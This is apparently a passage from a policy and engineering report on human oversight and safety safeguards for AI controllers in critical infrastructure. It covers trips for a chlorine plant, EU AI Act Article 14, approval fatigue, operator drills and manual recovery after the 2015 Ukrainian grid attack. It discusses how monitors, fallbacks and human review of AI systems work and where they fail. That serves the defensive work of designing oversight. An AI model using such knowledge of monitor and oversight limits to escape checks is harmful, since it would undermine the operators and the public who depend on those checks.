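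Engineers usually work backwards from a target. If the company will accept one harmful event in 1,000 years from this cause, the trip may fail at most 0.001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.02 of the time, or 1 time in 50. Weekly checks would barely keep the analyser within that limit, leaving almost no allowance for faults in the relay and the switch. The company also has to add the risk of harm from other causes, such as a wrong chemical delivery.

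The calculation starts from an estimate of how often the AI issues a dangerous setting, and this estimate is its weakest part. By the rule of three, an owner would need six years without a dangerous setting to show with 95% confidence that the AI issues no more than one every two years. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, does not let owners assume that an ordinary control system causes a dangerous fault less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A vendor therefore cannot remove the need for a trip by claiming that its AI almost never makes mistakes.

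The operator's figure of 1 in 10 is a common assumption for a trained person with a clear alarm and enough time. It would have been far too optimistic for the FirstEnergy control room in 2003. Only regular drills can show whether it is realistic for a particular plant.

### Where the safeguards fall short

Trips and hard limits have protected conventional plants for decades. There is less evidence that the full set of safeguards works with learned controllers, and much of that evidence comes from laboratory tests and companies' own accounts. Nobody appears to have published failure rates for an AI-controlled water plant with all of these safeguards. This gap matters least for the trip, which responds to the chlorine level regardless of how the AI behaves.

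Some processes have no lasting safe state. The water plant can keep its outlet valve closed only until the storage tank runs out. After that, the pipes lose pressure, firefighters may have no water, and contaminated groundwater can leak into them. An aircraft in flight or a ventilator keeping a patient alive cannot stop. In those cases, the fallback has to keep running, so it needs nearly as much design care as the main system. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires a backup controller to bring the system back within a deadline without leaving the safe region on the way.

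A monitor also needs a known safety envelope. For chlorine leaving a plant, a single measurement captures much of the danger. A power grid has thousands of changing flows and voltages, and a combination can be dangerous even if each value is acceptable alone. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that rules for switching to a backup controller are limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover. If they define that region too narrowly, the AI will be switched off much of the time. For an AI agent that writes work orders or changes network settings, it may be impossible to define such a region.

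False trips do harm as well. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators. Engineers can reduce both false and missed trips by using several sensors, but the way they combine the sensors matters. Suppose each analyser independently reads much too high 1% of the time and much too low 1% of the time:

| Trip rule | Chance of a false trip on a normal day | Chance of missing dangerous chlorine |
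|---|---|---|
| One analyser | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two analysers | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three analysers | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The two-of-three rule is much better than a single analyser on both counts, as long as the analysers don't all foul in the same dirty water. But it triples the number of instruments staff have to clean.

Small utilities will have the most trouble maintaining these safeguards. Checking one analyser for half an hour twice a week takes 52 hours a year, which an overstretched staff may not have. Nesti and colleagues found that their design added considerable complexity even for specialists working on a pendulum and a rover. A safeguard that staff cannot maintain may be worse than none if the owner gives the AI more authority because of it.

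Some safeguards are cheap. A day tank holds only about one day's supply of chlorine, which limits how much a runaway pump can add before someone has to refill the tank. A smaller pump also limits the dose, but one sized for the busiest hour can still add four times as much chlorine to each litre when the flow drops to a quarter of its peak at night. A utility that cannot keep a second analyser clean can limit the AI to making recommendations.

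## What human oversight requires in law and in practice

A utility that limits its AI to making recommendations still depends on someone who reads them properly and can refuse them. The fifth premise, that workable safeguards exist but owners must design them in, therefore has to hold for people as well as equipment. European law will soon require human oversight of some infrastructure AI, but it does not specify how much time, training and authority the overseer needs.

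### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
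- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

At the chlorine plant, a button that only stops the dosing pump would not meet the last requirement, because the button has to transfer control to a fallback.

Article 14 applies to the company that supplies the system. A separate article requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires people to approve every action, and Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, so this rule does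 not cover opening a dam gate.

The duty concerning automation bias is the hardest to enforce, because an operator can be aware of the bias and still approve a bad recommendation. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the plant manager decides how many screens the operator watches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there are still no clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

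### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

Most AI in a utility will probably fall outside these rules. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines set three conditions for a system to be high-risk under this category. The system must be a "safety component". It must help to run road traffic, essential digital infrastructure, or the electricity, gas, heating or water supply. And the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under the EU's 2022 directive. The same system could therefore be high-risk under this category at a large utility with that designation but not at a small one without it.

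The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusts traffic lights to suit the traffic | Analyses traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Water | Serves as a pressure sensor, or predicts sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicts pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
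| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasts demand, or warns operators of a likely outage |

A system can be high-risk without write access, as a pressure sensor can be even though it only takes measurements. The Commission's electricity examples are also hard to tell apart. An anomaly detector is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but one that helps an operator check the grid is not. The Commission also excludes a program that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand. It accepts that the program's errors could affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the program and that harm.

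The chlorine controller is hard to classify. The amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendment, explains that the supplier determines whether a system is intended for safety, and that a system meant only to optimise performance or automate a task has no safety function. A supplier could therefore present its controller as a way to save chemicals, and a regulator could reply that its failure would endanger everyone who drinks the water. The regulator seems to have the better argument when the controller sets the dose itself, but the published examples do not settle the question.

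### Why the duties now start in December 2027

The rules for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before then, an amending regulation took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The main reason was that suppliers still lacked the technical standards they needed to work out how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

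The delay is understandable, but it could leave a gap longer than 16 months. McCann FitzGerald explain that systems already in use before December 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but a private utility that installs a controller in 2027 might run it for years without having to meet Article 14. It is also unclear whether a controller's continued learning would eventually count as a significant design change.

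### Voluntary guidance and the American rules

The December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology creates no legal duties. CISA and ASD's ACSC state in it that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. The NSA (2025), which co-signed the guidance, lists human involvement in critical decisions among its main recommendations. The May 2026 allied guidance on AI agents is not binding either.

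An owner can make parts of the advice binding by writing them into its supplier contracts. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest requiring suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch off AI features. A large utility may be able to insist on these terms, but a small one buying a standard product has less bargaining power.

American electricity regulation is binding, but it mostly covers operators and equipment whether or not the software uses AI. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves reliability standards that NERC enforces across the high-voltage grid. The standards require grid organisations to staff their control rooms with certified operators and train them, in some cases on simulators. No federal electricity standard specifically on human oversight of AI appears to be in force. State regulators oversee most local networks. New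 York's September 2026 order requires utilities to report the AI they use but does not set a standard for supervising it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it are expected to define, assess and document their arrangements for human oversight, and to assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They decide for themselves how quickly the operator must be able to switch the system off, and how often to test this.

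### Ben Green's objection

Oversight rules could make matters worse if they assume abilities that people lack. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued this in 2022 after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the evidence did not support the policies' assumption that people could reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. The policies therefore gave officials a reason to adopt flawed systems, because a person would supposedly be watching, and let them blame that person when the systems failed.

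The Post Office scandal supports him. People already made every decision to prosecute and convict, so a rule requiring human involvement would have changed nothing.

Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suited the task and give evidence that the planned oversight worked. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it.

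Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight often fails and can create an illusion of control, but argue that organisations can design it deliberately and measure the results. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a supervisor who never prevents anything is not effective.

They also spread the work among several people. At a water plant, an operator could watch the dose in real time, an engineer could review a month of doses for gradual drift, and a compliance officer could order changes if the plant broke its rules. This partly answers Green, because the engineer has time to find patterns that the operator cannot see during a shift. But the framework is a proposal, which Gaube and colleagues apply only to example cases. They do not show that it has reduced accidents, and they leave open what to do when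 effective oversight is impossible.

Both sides want evidence that oversight works, but they disagree more about what to do until they have it. An owner could reasonably start using a program that orders office supplies and improve the supervision later. If a program can poison a town's water, it is safer to follow Green and require the evidence before giving the program write access.

### Four conditions an inspector could check

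In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on a decision, and intentions that suit the role. These conditions apply to oversight in general, but each suggests a practical check at the chlorine plant.

| Condition | At the chlorine plant | What an inspector could check |
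|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | The operator can switch to the fallback before badly dosed water leaves the tank | Ask whoever is on duty to do it, unannounced, and time how long the dose takes to change |
| Access to information | The operator has a chlorine reading that does not come from the AI's analyser | Simulate a fouled analyser in an exercise and see whether the operator finds the fault, and how |
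| Self-control | The operator is rested, alert and not overloaded | Compare the rosters with the number of requests per hour, and visit at 4 a.m. |
| Suitable intentions | The operator wants to prevent harm and loses nothing by acting | Read the bonus scheme and find out what happened to the last person who stopped the system |

An owner cannot make up for failing one condition by doing well on the others. Uber's safety driver had a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road, but was looking at her phone. The crew of Air France 447 were trying to save their aircraft and had full control of it, but they misunderstood what it was doing. The Post Office could have obtained Fujitsu's fault records and stopped its prosecutions, but it had a strong interest in believing that Horizon was reliable.

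Exercises can also test the common assumption that a trained operator fails to respond to 1 alarm in 10. If a plant's operators catch all of 10 simulated faults, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%, by the rule of three. They would have to catch 30 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10. That would take about seven months at one exercise a week, and operators who expect a test may be more alert than usual.

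### How many approvals one person can handle

Suppose a utility runs six AI programs, each proposing a new setting every five minutes. They generate 576 requests in an eight-hour shift. If other systems bring the total to 600, the operator has an average of 48 seconds for each request (28,800 seconds ÷ 600).

That leaves no time for anything else. After a ten-minute phone call, the operator would return to 12 or 13 waiting requests. If a proper check took two minutes, 600 checks would take 20 hours, and the utility would need two and a half people just to approve settings. One person could not check most of the requests properly.

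People then tend to keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Hospitals had a similar problem long before AI agents. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts from conventional prescribing software. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often right, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of alerts a day can easily dismiss one that matters.

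Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Dangerous AI recommendations might be far rarer than 1 in 100.

The utility has to fix this by sending the operator fewer requests, not by asking the operator to concentrate harder. It could let each program make small, reversible changes within fixed limits, and require approval only for changes that are large or hard to undo. If that left 12 requests a shift, the operator could spend ten minutes on each and still have six hours for other work.

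The other changes still need some review, but a sample can be enough. If an engineer checked 30 randomly chosen changes from each shift, five shifts would give a sample of 150. If 2% of all changes had the same fault, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty change. A sample of this size would probably miss a fault that affected one change in 10,000, so the plant also needs limits and trips that do not depend on anyone noticing the fault.

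Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. For the few decisions that need approval, the operator could write down a proposed action before seeing the AI's. This is manageable for 12 decisions a shift but would be impossible for 600.

### Alarm limits

Process plants have dealt with overloaded operators for decades, and their industry guides set limits on alarms. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, considers an average of one alarm every ten minutes acceptable for one operator. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood. These limits come more from industry experience than from controlled experiments, so they are better used as warning levels than as exact limits on what a person can handle.

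An approval request needs the operator's attention much as an alarm does, and usually takes more thought. At 600 requests a shift, the utility's operator would receive 12.5 every ten minutes, enough to count as an alarm flood for the whole shift even without any real alarms.

In 1994, there was an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which had conventional controls. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the refinery's two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. British safety investigators found that the number of alarms and the poor design of the displays had made it harder for them to work out what was wrong.

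Engineers can reduce the alarm load on operators by removing alarms that require no action and grouping those with a common cause. An AI system that ranks alarms may also help, as long as operators can still see the lowest-ranked ones.

### Rotation

Attention fades even when the workload is light. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand. Their detection of the jumps usually declined after the first half-hour, but it declined much less when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

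European airports apply the same idea to baggage screening. Screeners should not normally look at X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a time. They must then do something else for at least ten minutes. Keeping two screens staffed this way takes three people. A water company with one operator on the night shift cannot rotate staff this way, which is another reason to rely on automatic alarms instead of constant monitoring by a person.

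Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for people supervising AI agents. The idea is plausible, but following an agent through a long task differs from baggage screening because each handover could leave the new supervisor unsure of the plan. Rotating people between tasks would probably be better than rotating them in the middle of one.

### Authority to stop, and a record of who did

Operators may hesitate to stop a system if they expect to be punished for a mistake. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers in line with approved guidelines. If FirstEnergy's operators had prevented the blackout by disconnecting customers, the public would have seen only the outage the operators caused.

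The 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in the North Sea killed 167 people. During the fire, a neighbouring platform kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline while its manager consulted colleagues onshore. He could have stopped the pumping sooner, but interrupting production was expensive and he did not yet know how bad the fire was.

Giving operators the formal authority to intervene does not ensure that they will use it. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and many promise not to penalise them for it. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation has found that pilots abandon the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others end safely, which may teach pilots that the rule is too strict. An operator who has seen an AI system recover from several odd readings could draw the same conclusion about rules for intervening. Managers can counter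 this by reviewing cases where nobody stopped the system as well as those where someone did.

To show whether human oversight is working, a log should record what the AI proposed for each decision, what the operator could see, how long the operator took, what they chose and how it turned out. If the typical approval takes three seconds, operators aren't checking the recommendations. If operators keep rejecting the same kind of recommendation, engineers should look for a fault in the AI, the display or the training.

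Operators will stop the system less often if managers use the logs to discipline people who stopped it unnecessarily. It is safer to use the logs mainly to improve the system, and to punish only deliberate misconduct.

### Practising without the automation

People who serve as a fallback need to practice with the automation switched off. Experiments suggest that operators lose their understanding of a system sooner than their physical skills, so rehearsing the physical steps once a year is not enough. CISA and ASD's ACSC value human involvement partly because it keeps people trained for emergencies. After the 2003 blackout, NERC called for every grid operator to have at least five days a year of emergency training and drills using realistic simulations.

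At the chlorine plant, a useful drill might begin with the AI system switched off and one analyser giving a false reading. The operator would have to find the fault, measure the chlorine by hand, set a dose and keep it steady for several hours. Managers could then compare the time taken with the intervention window. Drills on the live plant carry some risk, so the first attempts should use a simulator or a spare pump.

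There is little direct evidence of how often operators of AI-controlled plants need to practise. An owner can start with drills every three months and hold them more often if performance drops between drills. The strongest evidence that the ability to intervene is worth keeping comes from a real attack.

### How Ukrainian operators restored power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They used stolen passwords, remote-access software and conventional malware, and no use of AI was reported. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway described the attack in a 2016 analysis for the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

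The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected e-mail attachments. From there they reached the control systems and opened circuit breakers at one substation after another. In one control room, staff watched the cursor move across the screen and open breakers. They had the information they needed to intervene but could not regain control from where they sat.

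The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report outages, and switched off backup power supplies. At some substations they overwrote the software in the devices that passed on commands from the control room. The companies could not operate the breakers there remotely, even after they had secured their computers.

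Staff therefore drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours, and the companies kept running parts of their networks manually while they repaired the control systems.

This worked because the breakers had manual controls that did not rely on the damaged equipment, and the companies still had crews who knew how to use them. The crews also had to work in the right order, so someone had to tell them, without the usual screens, which lines were safe to energise and how much load each could take. These companies were used to operating by hand. Analysts warned at the time that some more heavily automated American utilities might take longer to recover.

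The recovery did not stop the attack, and six hours without power would be too long for a hospital whose generator failed. But the recovery shows that people can be an effective fallback after control is lost, which is a different job from catching an error before it does harm. The preparation is much the same whether or not the lost control system used AI, since crews need the same keys, diagrams and radios.

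The number of crews largely determines how long recovery takes. Suppose a company has to visit 30 substations, and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive. Ten crews could finish in two hours, while three would need six hours and 40 minutes. A company that plans to cut its field staff after installing AI can estimate beforehand how much longer an outage would last, and check the estimate in a drill using only the crews it plans to keep.
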